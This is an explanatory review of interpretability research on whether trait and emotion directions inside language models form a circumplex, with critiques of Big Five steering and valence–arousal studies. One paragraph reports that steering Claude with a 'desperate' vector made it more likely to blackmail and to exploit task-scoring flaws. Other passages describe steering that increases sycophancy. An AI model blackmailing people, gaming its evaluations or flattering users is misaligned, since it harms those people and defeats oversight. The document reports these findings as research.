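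The two components together cover 59% of the variance, whereas a perfect circle would leave nothing outside its plane. Reaching 90% takes 21 components. Another way to count dimensions is the participation ratio, which is

(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …)

where the *λ*s are the eigenvalues. If *k* dimensions are equally large and the rest are empty, the ratio is *k*, so traits confined to a plane can't score above 2. The model's directions score 5.16. The smaller dimensions aren't just noise either, because the Mantel correlation was still 0.61 after the researchers removed the first component from every direction.

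So the 385 traits as a whole don't lie on one circle. The interpersonal ones still might, since human personality also needs about five dimensions and still contains a circle. The gap between 37% and 22% isn't evidence against a circle either. The two dimensions would be equally large if the scales were spread evenly around a circle, but the size of a component depends on how many scales of each kind the quiz includes, and people suggested the scales without any plan for covering the space evenly.

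Geng and colleagues state two main limits. They studied only one model, and they did not steer it with the directions, so a matching geometry doesn't show that the model uses it. A third limit is that the study relied on a model to judge whether an answer expressed the intended trait. In a check of the answers this model kept, the majority view of four human annotators agreed with its judgment for 79%.

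The geometry of character traits may be part of a more general geometry of word meanings, in which evaluation plays a large part. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) used sets of opposite words to build directions for 32 scales of meaning, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. In two Llama models, the cosines between scales closely tracked the correlations in a survey of 1,750 Americans, who had rated words like "army" and "city" on them. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results. The first three components covered more than 45% of the variance in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 9.4% if the 32 directions had been at right angles. The first component ran from good to bad in both the models and the survey.

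### Why this does not test the circle

A high Mantel correlation shows that two tables of relations between traits resemble each other, but not that the traits form a circle. The correlation would be just as high if both tables had simple structure. Nobody has shown that the quiz ratings form a circle either. Fiction has many domineering villains, so warmth and dominance may not be at right angles in those ratings.

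The plane that Geng and colleagues found also doesn't match the interpersonal circle, whose axes are warmth and dominance. The plane has a warmth axis, but its other axis separates the knowledgeable from the ignorant rather than the bossy from the timid. Dominance could lie in one of the smaller dimensions or be spread across several.

Another problem is that the two ends of each scale are opposites by construction, so a plot of all 770 ends would look balanced around its centre, and a casual reader could easily mistake it for a circle.

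The order of the two traits in each pair is also arbitrary. The quiz has mad–glad but also positive–negative, so some directions point towards the better quality and others towards the worse. This undermines one of the paper's checks. The average of all 385 directions is only 6.8% as long as a typical direction, and the mean cosine between directions is 0.003. Geng and colleagues conclude from this that no common direction dominates. But if you flip each of 385 equally long arrows at random, their average will typically be 1/√385, or 5.1%, as long as a single arrow, even if they all lie along the same line. The check would therefore miss a strong general factor of desirability.

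### How to test the angles

Geng and colleagues have released their code, processed data, prompts and scenarios, which is enough for a proper test.

1. Pick out the scales that concern how people treat one another, without looking at the model's directions. Set aside a few clear ones to define warmth and dominance, and keep the rest for the test.
2. Average the warmth scales, with the warm end first in each, and scale the result to length 1. Do the same for dominance. The angle between these two directions is already informative, because the interpersonal circle predicts 90 degrees.
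3. If it is close to 90 degrees, remove the small overlap and find each remaining scale's coordinates on the two axes. They give its angle *θ* and the length *ℓ* of its shadow in the plane, where a full-length shadow has *ℓ* = 1.
4. Compare the cosine between every two scales with *ℓ*₁*ℓ*₂ cos(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂). The difference between the two is what the scales share outside the plane. If these differences are near zero, two coordinates are enough to predict how the scales are related, as the circumplex requires.
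5. Check how the scales are spread. The rotation test works unchanged on two-ended scales because it squares the coordinates, so it doesn't matter which end comes first. Gaps should be measured around half the circle, since cold–warm is the same line as warm–cold.
6. Repeat all of this on the human ratings. If they don't form a circle, a model that resembles them shouldn't either.

Simple structure with two clusters could also pass the fourth step, but not the fifth.

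None of these steps tests whether opposite traits have opposite directions. To test that, the researcher would have the model answer the same scenarios without playing a character, then subtract the average of those neutral answers from each end separately. This would give one direction for "joyful" and another for "miserable".

### Claims that traits are independent

The 2025 workshop paper *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compared three sets of traits in three families of models. Directions for the Big Five and for the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people on four either-or scales, were nearly at right angles, with an effective rank of 97 to 99%. Directions for a set of traits chosen ad hoc were "substantially correlated", with an effective rank of 85%.

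Effective rank measures how evenly a set of directions spreads over the dimensions open to it. The usual definition starts from the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues that principal component analysis gives without subtracting an average. If *p*ᵢ is each singular value's share of their total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Five directions at right angles have five equal shares, so their effective rank is 5, or 100% of the maximum. Five identical directions have an effective rank of 1, or 20%. The table gives cases in between, calculated from this definition for directions of equal length.

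| Arrangement | Effective rank |
| --- | --- |
| Five directions, all at right angles | 100% |
| Five directions, every pair with a cosine of 0.3 | 97% |
| Even circle of eight, with 59% of each direction's variance in the plane | 90% |
| Even circle of eight, entirely in the plane | 25% |

Five traits could all overlap noticeably and still score 97%. Some researchers square the singular values before taking shares, which would give the same five traits 86%, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its formula. The third row matters more here because real trait directions contain much that is specific to each trait. This alone raises the effective rank of a circle above the ad hoc set's 85%, so a high effective rank rules out a perfect circle but not a noisy one.

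The result depends largely on which traits are chosen. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five by looking for factors that don't correlate, so right angles between them are unsurprising. Right angles are also compatible with a circle, because warmth and dominance alone should have an effective rank of 100% whether or not arrogance and tact lie between them. The workshop paper attributes independence mainly to the design of the framework, not to the model. It also found that forcing the directions to right angles hardly changed the model's behaviour.

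The results conflict even for the Big Five. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) found "substantial geometric dependence" between the directions for the five traits in a Llama and a Mistral model, each with about 8 billion parameters.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, call their directions "approximately orthogonal", but some of their own figures suggest otherwise. They extracted ten directions, one for each end of the Big Five, from the same Qwen model that Geng and colleagues used. If the factors were independent, the cosines between ends of different factors would all be close to 0. The paper discusses these four:

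| Pair | Cosine | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 | 41° |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 | 51° |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 | 53° |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 | 136° |

Calm and dependable are closer to each other than neighbouring octants on an ideal interpersonal circle, which have a cosine of 0.71. Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable, and add that the side effects are predictable. That may be a good reason to keep using the directions, but they are still not independent.

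The overlap between "careless" and "outgoing" may also be partly due to how the paper defines "careless", which it describes as spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation. The strong negative cosines between the two ends of each factor are weak evidence of real opposition, because the prompts build in some of that opposition. For example, to get the direction for "consistent", the researchers contrasted a preference for traditional methods with a preference for novel ones, and they define the opposite end, "inventive", by novelty.

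The extraction method can also affect whether traits appear independent. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then used linear regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted each trait's score, and the five directions were nearly at right angles to one another. When they instead used the direction in which the activations varied most for each trait, the directions for different traits tended to coincide.

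Regression and subtraction can disagree when traits are correlated. Suppose a model records agreeableness in one number and conscientiousness in another, and the characters' scores on the two correlate at 0.5. Characters who are high in agreeableness will also tend to be somewhat high in conscientiousness. Subtracting the average for less agreeable characters from the average for more agreeable ones therefore gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.5). Doing the same for conscientiousness gives (0.5, 1), and the cosine between the two directions is 0.8. Regression gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, because the first number is enough to predict agreeableness and the second is enough to predict conscientiousness. Subtraction includes whatever tends to accompany a trait in the sample, and regression leaves it out. The circumplex is a claim about which traits occur together, so subtraction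 is better suited to testing it, provided the sample of characters is representative.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues started from whole characters instead of traits. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from "gamer" to "oracle", and averaged the activations for each role over up to 1,200 answers. They then used principal component analysis to find how the roles differed.

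The first component was almost the same in every model. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The models' default character, the helpful assistant, was only 3% of the component's length from one end, but nearer the middle on the next nine components. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first component as similarity to the assistant. They define the Assistant Axis more directly, as the default character's average activation minus the average over all the roles. The cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model.

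The remaining components are harder to name and differ more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager. *Where is the Mind?*, a 2026 paper on whether language models have individual minds, draws on this work to argue that the space of personas is "remarkably low-dimensional". That description is fair compared with the thousands of dimensions in a model's activations, but the space still has more than the two dimensions of a plane. The table shows how many components Lu and colleagues needed to cover 70% of the variance, for the roles and for their separate list of 240 traits.

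| Model | Roles | Traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 7 |

Geng and colleagues' traits would also need at least four dimensions. In both studies, there are roughly one or two large dimensions followed by many smaller ones. The traits therefore don't form a single line or a circle, and they aren't all independent.

The 240 traits vary mainly along a line from calm and conscientious to mercurial and edgy (in Llama, more from agreeable to antagonistic). This line resembles the main one among roles. The four cosines from Feng and colleagues fit it well, with calm and dependable towards one end and careless, nervous and outgoing towards the other. The "competence" component in Geng and colleagues' model may fit it too, since its precise, diligent and factual end sounds a lot like an AI assistant. If so, part of what looks like a human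 dimension of personality would be distance from the model's default character. Computing an Assistant Axis for that model and measuring its cosine with the component would settle this.

Interpersonal traits show up most clearly in Gemma's third trait component, which has accommodating, empathetic and gregarious at one end and dominant and arrogant at the other. The interpersonal circle instead puts warmth and dominance at right angles, but a single component can't show whether other dimensions separate them. The 240 traits would suit a fuller test, because each has its own direction and they include dominant, arrogant, callous, reserved, accommodating, empathetic and gregarious, which come from most parts of the circle. However, the prompts that suppress a trait ask for the opposite behaviour, so some opposition is built in here as well.

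The Assistant Axis would complicate the test of opposites on Geng and colleagues' data. Playing almost any character moves a model away from its default, so subtracting neutral answers from "joyful" and "miserable" answers would leave the two directions with a shared component. Like a general factor, this component could give even perfect opposites a positive cosine. A researcher would need to report the angles before and after removing the Assistant Axis.

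The origin of the axis is less clear. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same components in a version of Gemma without assistant training, and suggest that the components come from the text models first learn to predict. However, they had this earlier version process answers that the finished assistant had written. The match therefore shows that both versions represent the same text similarly, which is a weaker result than a match using answers the earlier version had written itself.

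Any such map may also depend on which character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted traits such as assertiveness while models played different characters, and found that the direction for the same trait changed with the character. Geng and colleagues' data also suggest this. Directions for the same trait, extracted from different pairs of characters, had a median similarity of 0.595, or an angle of 53 degrees. Part of that angle is noise from the small number of answers per character, and much of it may lie outside any plane that the traits share. But neighbouring octants are only 45 degrees apart, so a researcher who wants to place traits on a circle should first check that their positions stay the same when the character changes.

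## Are emotions arranged in a circle inside language models?

Nobody has yet tested whether the directions of character traits form a circle, but researchers have looked for a circle among emotions. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* that emotions form a circle inside three language models. It resembles Russell's circle of human feelings, with valence (unpleasant to pleasant) on one axis and arousal (calm to activated) on the other. This is the most direct claim so far to have found a psychological circumplex in a model's activations. Sun and colleagues also steered a model around the circle and measured its sycophancy.

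Researchers compute an emotion vector in the same way as a trait direction, and it doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

### How Sun and colleagues found their circle

The three models were Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each one, the procedure was as follows.

1. The researchers took GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, and kept the comments with only one label.
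2. They averaged the model's activations at the last token of the comments for each emotion, then subtracted the average for neutral comments. This gave 27 emotion vectors.
3. They asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to 1. Llama rated excitement at 0.87 for valence and 0.93 for arousal, and sadness at −0.80 and −0.60.
4. They found the principal components of the vectors and used regression to work out which mixture of components best predicted the valence ratings. They did the same for arousal and made the two axes perpendicular.
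5. They plotted the 27 vectors on these axes and fitted a circle to them. Their measure of circularity is the average distance from the circle's centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances, so a higher number means a tighter ring.

The last two columns of the table show how well the emotions' positions on each axis correlate with the ratings.

| Model | Circularity | Valence | Arousal |
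| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.08 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.13 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.76 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Llama's first principal component alone correlates with valence at up to 0.89, so the regression is hardly necessary for finding the valence axis. No single component correlates with arousal at more than 0.54, so finding the arousal axis requires a regression that combines several components. The emotions therefore have one dominant dimension and a much weaker second one.

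### Does the plot show a circle?

The ratings partly determine the layout of the plot. An emotion's positions on the valence and arousal axes are the regression's predictions of its valence and arousal ratings, apart from scale. If the ratings form a ring and the predictions are good, the predictions will form a rough ring too. Sun and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed, because the ratings are of single words and the vectors come from whole comments. A good fit shows that the activations contain information about valence and arousal, but not that the emotions would form a circle if nobody had used ratings to choose the axes.

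With only 27 emotions, regression can also fit noise. Ten components of pure noise would typically predict the ratings with a correlation of about 0.62. A better check is to test the axes on words the regression never used. Across 44,728 English words, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues attribute the low figure for arousal to the lack of context, since how arousing a word is depends on the situation.

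The arousal axis also depends on whose ratings the researchers use. When they replaced the models' ratings with human ones, the new valence axis had a cosine of more than 0.90 with the old one. For arousal, they report only that the cosine stayed above 0.65, which allows an angle of up to 49 degrees between the two axes. That is enough to move an emotion into the next sector of a circle with eight sectors.

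The circularity scores are hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues don't compare them with what chance would produce. A shapeless cloud of points, normally distributed in both directions, would score about 1.9. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, slightly more than Qwen3-14B's emotions. Llama's score of 4.08 is higher, but the measure doesn't depend on where the points lie around the circle, so two tight clusters on opposite sides of the centre would get an extremely high score.

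Llama's own ratings come close to that arrangement. Measured from their average, the 27 pairs of ratings have a circularity of about 3.8, so the ratings alone could account for most of Llama's score. However, 25 of the 27 emotions lie within 45 degrees of the horizontal, on either the pleasant or the unpleasant side. In an evenly spaced circle, only about half would. The other two, sadness and disappointment, are at the bottom, and the top quarter is empty.

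Opposite positions on the plot are weak evidence too. The researchers contrasted each emotion with neutral text, which allows joy and sadness to point in similar directions, but they then subtracted the average of all 27 vectors, which can create opposites. The cosines from before the subtraction would show whether joy and sadness really oppose each other. Repeatedly shuffling the ratings among the emotions, refitting the axes and recalculating the circularity would provide the missing comparison with chance. The gap and rotation tests would check the spacing.

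### Steering at twelve angles

To test whether the axes affect behaviour, Sun and colleagues steered Llama in 12 directions in the plane, 30 degrees apart, at 45 strengths. The model responded to 130 emotionally neutral prompts, such as a request to describe someone opening a letter. An automatic scorer rated the valence and arousal of each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the changes at the greatest strength.

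| Steering direction | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (pleasant) | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| 90° (activated) | about 0 | +0.50 |
| 180° (unpleasant) | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| 270° (calm) | about 0 | −0.16 |

Steering towards pleasantness raised arousal about as much as steering towards arousal did. On a circle with perpendicular axes, it shouldn't have changed arousal at all. Steering away from pleasantness also raised arousal. The average rise across the two directions was about 0.35, with one about 0.14 above that average and the other about 0.14 below. An angle between the axes can account only for the 0.14, because it would raise arousal in one direction and lower it by the same amount in the other.

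Sun and colleagues explain the rise by noting that people tend to rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language. This fits the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal that critics of Russell's circle describe. But strong steering can also produce abnormal text, and a scorer might mistake some kinds of garbled writing for excitement. In other tests, 84% to 94% of answers were abnormal when the researchers pushed valence down at the greatest strength. Fewer than 2% were abnormal at strengths up to 0.20, so the arousal scores at those strengths would be better evidence.

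The researchers also measured sycophancy by including the user's opinion with multiple-choice questions and counting how often the model's answer matched it. On political questions from a test called Political Typology, Llama agreed with the user 78% of the time without steering. Lowering arousal reduced agreement to 61%, and raising arousal increased it to 84%. On questions about language research, lowering arousal reduced agreement from 97% to 84%. The effect was small on philosophical questions, where agreement ranged from 65% to 71%, compared with 69% without steering. Steering along random directions had little effect.

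These results don't give sycophancy a clear position on the emotion circle. Making valence more negative reduced agreement on the political questions further, to 47%. On the questions about language research, agreement fell from 97% to 91% with more negative valence and to 85% with more positive valence. If sycophancy had a fixed angle on the circle, shifting valence in the opposite direction should have increased agreement. The 97% baseline left little room for an increase, but that doesn't explain why agreement fell in both directions.

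Sun and colleagues argue that their axes control sycophancy better than vectors for single emotions. On the political questions, the valence axis did outperform all the single-emotion vectors they list, but the arousal axis did not, since subtracting one of those vectors at the same strength reduced agreement to 57%. Arousal steering also changed how often the models refused requests, and they suggest that it works by making words typical of compliance, such as "sure" and "here", more likely. If so, the plane affects behaviour partly through word choice, and a model could agree more without being in anything like an excited state.

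### The same axes in Claude and in a model without assistant training

In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic provide better evidence for the two axes, because they found the axes without using ratings. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories in which characters experienced one of 171 emotions. They averaged Claude's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all 171. The first principal component of the resulting vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66.

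They also found that the vectors affect behaviour. According to Choi and Weber's (2026) summary in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, adding the vector for "desperate" made Claude more likely to resort to blackmail and to exploit flaws in how a task was scored, while adding "calm" made it less likely to do either. These effects of single vectors don't show that the emotions together form a circle.

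Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis with a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. The original stories weren't public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 to the same design and recorded Gemma's activations as it processed them. The table shows how strongly single components correlated with valence and arousal in each study. The figures for Llama are the best from any layer, while those for Claude and Gemma come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Gemma's correlations peaked slightly later in the model, at 0.75 for valence and 0.74 for arousal. Sun and colleagues compared their components with the model's own ratings, while the other studies used human ratings.

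| Model | Valence | Arousal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-8B (Sun and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Hollowell) | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated, despite the close match, because the match depends on the number of emotions and on the layer. When Hollowell randomly cut the list to 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component two times out of three, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. The size of the list probably explains why Sun and colleagues found no single component for arousal. In the first half of Gemma's layers, the correlation between the second component and arousal changed sign, and it became reliably positive only from layer 27 of 46.

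The emotions don't lie in a plane either. In Hollowell's data, the first three components explain 27%, 13% and 12% of the variance, so the third is almost as large as the second, and the plane of the first two leaves out 60%. Hollowell calls the arrangement a circumplex because emotions such as outraged, playful, loving and depressed fall in the expected quarters of the plot. This is a useful check on the axes, but emotions could fill all four quarters without lying on a circle.

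The choice of stories also affects how strong the arousal axis appears. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) examined two other models and found correlations with valence of 0.83 and 0.76, close to Claude's. For arousal, the correlations peaked at 0.21 or less when one of these models, Apertus-8B, had written the stories. They were more than twice as high when the other, Gemma-4-E4B, had written them, regardless of which model read them. Gemma's stories may vary more in intensity, so a weak arousal axis may be due to the text as much as to the model.

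Some of the structure comes from the words themselves. Before its first layer, a model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token. Hollowell averaged these lists over the same stories and found that the first component already correlated with valence at 0.48, and that "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96. The correlation with arousal was only 0.18, so Gemma's layers seem to build most of the arousal axis. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the Claude study with fixed word vectors, which don't change with context. Those vectors could identify the emotion in stories on new topics, even when the writer had been forbidden to name it. A story about a desperate man may mention his arrest and the loss of his job, and such words tend to appear near "desperate" in other texts. The fixed vectors for the emotion words alone, without any stories, reproduced most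 of the result.

Models that represent emotions similarly don't necessarily behave similarly either. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared how 21 emotions relate to one another in small models of five designs and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 correlated at 0.81, although they behaved in opposite ways on a measure of compliance.

### A V instead of a circle

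Choi and Weber instead found that emotions were arranged in a V in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They asked each model to name the emotion in comments from the GoEmotions dataset and kept the activations for the answers it got right. For every pair of emotions, they trained a simple classifier to tell the activations apart and used its accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. In a two-dimensional map of these distances, neutral was at the point of the V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other.

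The maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80. Choi and Weber estimated chance by shuffling the emotion labels, a kind of test that Sun and colleagues did not run on their circle. But a map that captured only valence could also do better than chance, so the test doesn't show that the second dimension is arousal.

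The V might be a horseshoe, the curve that appears when items vary along a single line. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so once two emotions are easy to tell apart, moving them further apart hardly changes the measured distance. This can bend a straight line from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant into a curve. Choi and Weber repeated the analysis with cosine distances, which don't level off once emotions are easy to tell apart, and again found a match with the human ratings, so the accuracy measure can't be the whole explanation. The most informative comparison would be between emotions with similar valence but different arousal, such as anger and sadness. If the second dimension is only a bend in the first, it shouldn't separate them consistently.

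Distances along the curve support the idea that one line accounts for most of the emotions' arrangement. Choi and Weber used Isomap, which measures distance through chains of neighbouring points and can straighten a bent line. With one dimension, Isomap preserved the emotions' neighbourhoods clearly better than a method that uses straight-line distances. With two or more, the difference was slight. Choi and Weber conclude that the space is almost flat and that ordinary linear directions are good enough for most purposes.

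Yet neither a V nor a circle accounts for most of the distances. Gemma's map of 20 emotions had a participation ratio of about 17, out of a possible 19. The ceiling on accuracy inflates this figure by making all well-separated pairs look equally far apart, but a ratio this high still means that the two-dimensional map leaves out a great deal.

### What happens when researchers impose a circle

Researchers can also train a model to arrange emotions in a circle. In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) did this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. They placed 12 emotions at 30-degree intervals and added a trainable layer to each of several existing models. One training method pushed the embeddings of different emotions apart regardless of how similar the emotions were. The circular method made the cosine between two texts' embeddings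 match the cosine of the angle between their emotions.

One score measures how well the results matched psychological distances on the circle, and the other measures how well a clustering program could sort the texts by emotion. Both have a maximum of 1. The table shows the averages for mE5, a model designed to produce embeddings, and for Llama-3.2-3B, which generates text.

| Training | mE5: match | mE5: sorting | Llama: match | Llama: sorting |
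| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Push all emotions apart | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Circular | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Even without circular training, the models matched the circle to some extent. But the measure adds extra distance between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, so a model that represented only valence would also partly match. Circular training improved the match considerably and made the embeddings easier to plot and interpret. It also kept sorting accuracy stable when the researchers reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions.

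Arranging the emotions in a circle made similar ones harder to tell apart. In a high-dimensional space, all 12 emotions can be at right angles to one another, whereas neighbours on the circle are only 30 degrees apart, and adding more emotions shrinks that angle. With few emotions, the circular embeddings sorted texts about as well as the others, but with many emotions and many dimensions they did worse. Training a model only to predict text or to tell emotions apart therefore provides little pressure to put them all on one circle. The same would apply to character traits, because a plane that makes tact and deference easy to compare also puts them close together.

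### Rings that represent a single variable

Even a perfect circle of emotion vectors would differ from the ring of weekdays that Engels and colleagues described in 2024. Each position on that ring represents a single day, whereas a comment can express joy and sadness together, each with its own strength.

Engels and colleagues also reported that their rings represented time as continuous, so that "early Monday" would lie slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by having the model predict the hour at which something would happen. Moving the activation for a weekday halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. They also found a direction outside the ring by comparing early and late times. Moving the activation the same distance in that direction changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The model therefore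 represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the ring.

They then tried sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activation stayed in line with one of the days, whereas on a continuous ring an even split should put it between the two. It also moved towards the centre, ending up 21% to 27% closer than when the sentence was certain. Distance from the centre therefore reflected how definite the day was, much as it reflects how strongly a person shows a style in an interpersonal circle.

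When Gupta and colleagues changed only the final weekday in each passage and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the activations separated into seven clusters. The preceding words had mostly shifted all seven days together, which made activations from ordinary text seem to fill the gaps between the days. A researcher could use the same method on traits, changing only the trait in an otherwise identical passage, to check whether points that seem to lie between two traits do so because of the trait or the context.

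A model can also contain a ring without using it. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues on models that represent cyclic concepts in a circle but don't always calculate with it. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that such circles can arise from correlations in the training text. Other curved representations may be more continuous. Researchers have reported that models represent numbers as a helix and colours in a map that resembles human perception. Gupta and colleagues suggest colour as a better test because it varies continuously, unlike the day of the week.

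Their experiments also reveal a problem with using smooth steering as evidence for a continuous circle. The model's output changed in steps when they moved around the weekday ring at an early layer, but more smoothly at a late layer. Sun and colleagues steered at every layer at once, so even if the text's emotional tone changed gradually with the angle, that wouldn't show whether the earlier layers represent emotions as a continuous range or as separate states. Steering at one early layer, in steps much smaller than 30 degrees, would be a better test.

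## Does steering one trait change the others as a circle predicts?

The angles between trait directions matter to developers only if they predict what a model does. Researchers can test this by steering the model along one trait's direction, scoring many traits in the text it writes, and comparing the changes with those each arrangement predicts. Sun and colleagues did something similar for valence and arousal. For character traits, researchers have mostly steered the Big Five, and the results so far look more like a general factor than a circle or a set of independent axes.

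### What each arrangement predicts

Suppose a push of size *d* points at angle *A* on the interpersonal circle. It adds *d* cos *A* of warmth and *d* sin *A* of dominance, so a trait at angle *B* changes by

*d*(cos *A* cos *B* + sin *A* sin *B*) = *d* cos(*A* − *B*)

The table applies this to a push of size 1 towards warmth. The last column assumes that the traits share only a general factor of desirability.

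| Trait scored | Circle | Separate axes | General factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm (0°) | +1 | +1 | rises |
| Enthusiastic (45°) | +0.71 | 0 | rises |
| Dominant (90°) | 0 | 0 | little change |
| Arrogant (135°) | −0.71 | 0 | falls |
| Cold (180°) | −1 | −1 | falls |
| Submissive (270°) | 0 | 0 | little change |
| Overly accommodating (315°) | +0.71 | 0 | falls |
| Conscientious (outside the plane) | 0 | 0 | rises |

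The last two rows are the most useful because a circle and a general factor predict different results for them. Being overly accommodating is a fault close to warmth, and conscientiousness is a virtue that has little to do with warmth. For enthusiasm and arrogance, both arrangements predict the same sign.

The formula also implies that cross-effects are symmetrical, since cos(*A* − *B*) equals cos(*B* − *A*). At equal steering strength, steering toward warmth should raise enthusiasm exactly as much as steering toward enthusiasm raises warmth.

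Steering the Big Five is a poor way to distinguish a circle from independent axes. In people, extraversion and agreeableness lie almost a quarter-turn apart on the interpersonal circle, so both arrangements predict that steering one will barely change the other. A large effect would be evidence against both.

### The Big Five in Llama and Ministral

Bhandari and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each of the Big Five traits. They asked the steered models questions from a personality questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. Each effect is the score after steering up minus the score after steering down, so it can't exceed 4.

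In Llama, steering openness changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by −3.5. In Ministral, it changed openness and agreeableness by 3.3 points each. Across the five traits and two models, steering changed another trait at least as much as the intended one in eight cases out of ten.

The researchers then adjusted the five directions to be at right angles to each other. The intended changes stayed the same on average, while the largest cross-effects shrank from 2.85 to 2.55 points. The table gives all the effects in Llama after this adjustment.

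| Change in | Steering openness | Steering conscientiousness | Steering extraversion | Steering agreeableness | Steering neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 2.90 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.89 | −1.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.90 | 2.89 | −0.38 | 2.78 | −2.50 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | −1.11 | 3.00 | 2.44 | −1.63 |
| Agreeableness | 2.70 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 3.67 | −3.13 |
| Neuroticism | −3.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.11 | 3.25 |

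The cross-effects mostly reflect a general factor. If you reverse neuroticism so that a higher score is desirable on every trait, 18 of the 20 cross-effects are positive, and in Ministral all 20 are. Bhandari and colleagues similarly describe the changes as movement along "a broader social axis".

If every push changed the five traits in the same proportions and differed only in strength, a single pattern would account for all of the total squared effect. The best single pattern accounts for 88% of it in Llama and 94% in Ministral. The figure would be 20% for five independent traits and 50% for five traits spread evenly around a circle. Traits bunched on one side of a circle could also give a high figure, but extraversion and agreeableness are not bunched in people. Steering agreeableness raised extraversion by 2.44 points in Llama and 2.22 in Ministral, whereas the human circle predicts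 almost no change.

In Llama, increasing either conscientiousness or extraversion lowers the other, which accounts for most of what the single pattern doesn't explain. This is consistent with the overlap between "outgoing" and "careless" that Feng and colleagues found in Qwen.

### Why right angles don't keep traits apart

The effect of steering trait *i* on trait *j* depends on the angle between *i*'s steering direction and the direction the later layers use to express *j*. Researchers don't know the second direction, so they substitute *j*'s steering direction, which may be a poor match. This could explain why steering one trait still changed others after the steering directions were made orthogonal.

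In the earlier example of a model that records agreeableness in one number and conscientiousness in another, subtracting averages gave the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Gram–Schmidt, the usual step-by-step method, keeps the first direction and removes the part of the second that lies along it, which leaves (−0.3, 0.6). The two directions are now at right angles, but steering along either one still changes both traits. Steering along the first raises conscientiousness by half as much as agreeableness. Steering along the second raises conscientiousness and lowers agreeableness by half as much.

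Other reasons are specific to the method that Bhandari and colleagues used. It picks a layer for each trait and prompt, and right angles mean less if two traits are steered at different layers. It also projects the directions onto a smaller shared space. *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method, describes this space as low-rank, meaning that it has few dimensions. If it has fewer than five, the five directions can't all stay at right angles to each other after the projection.

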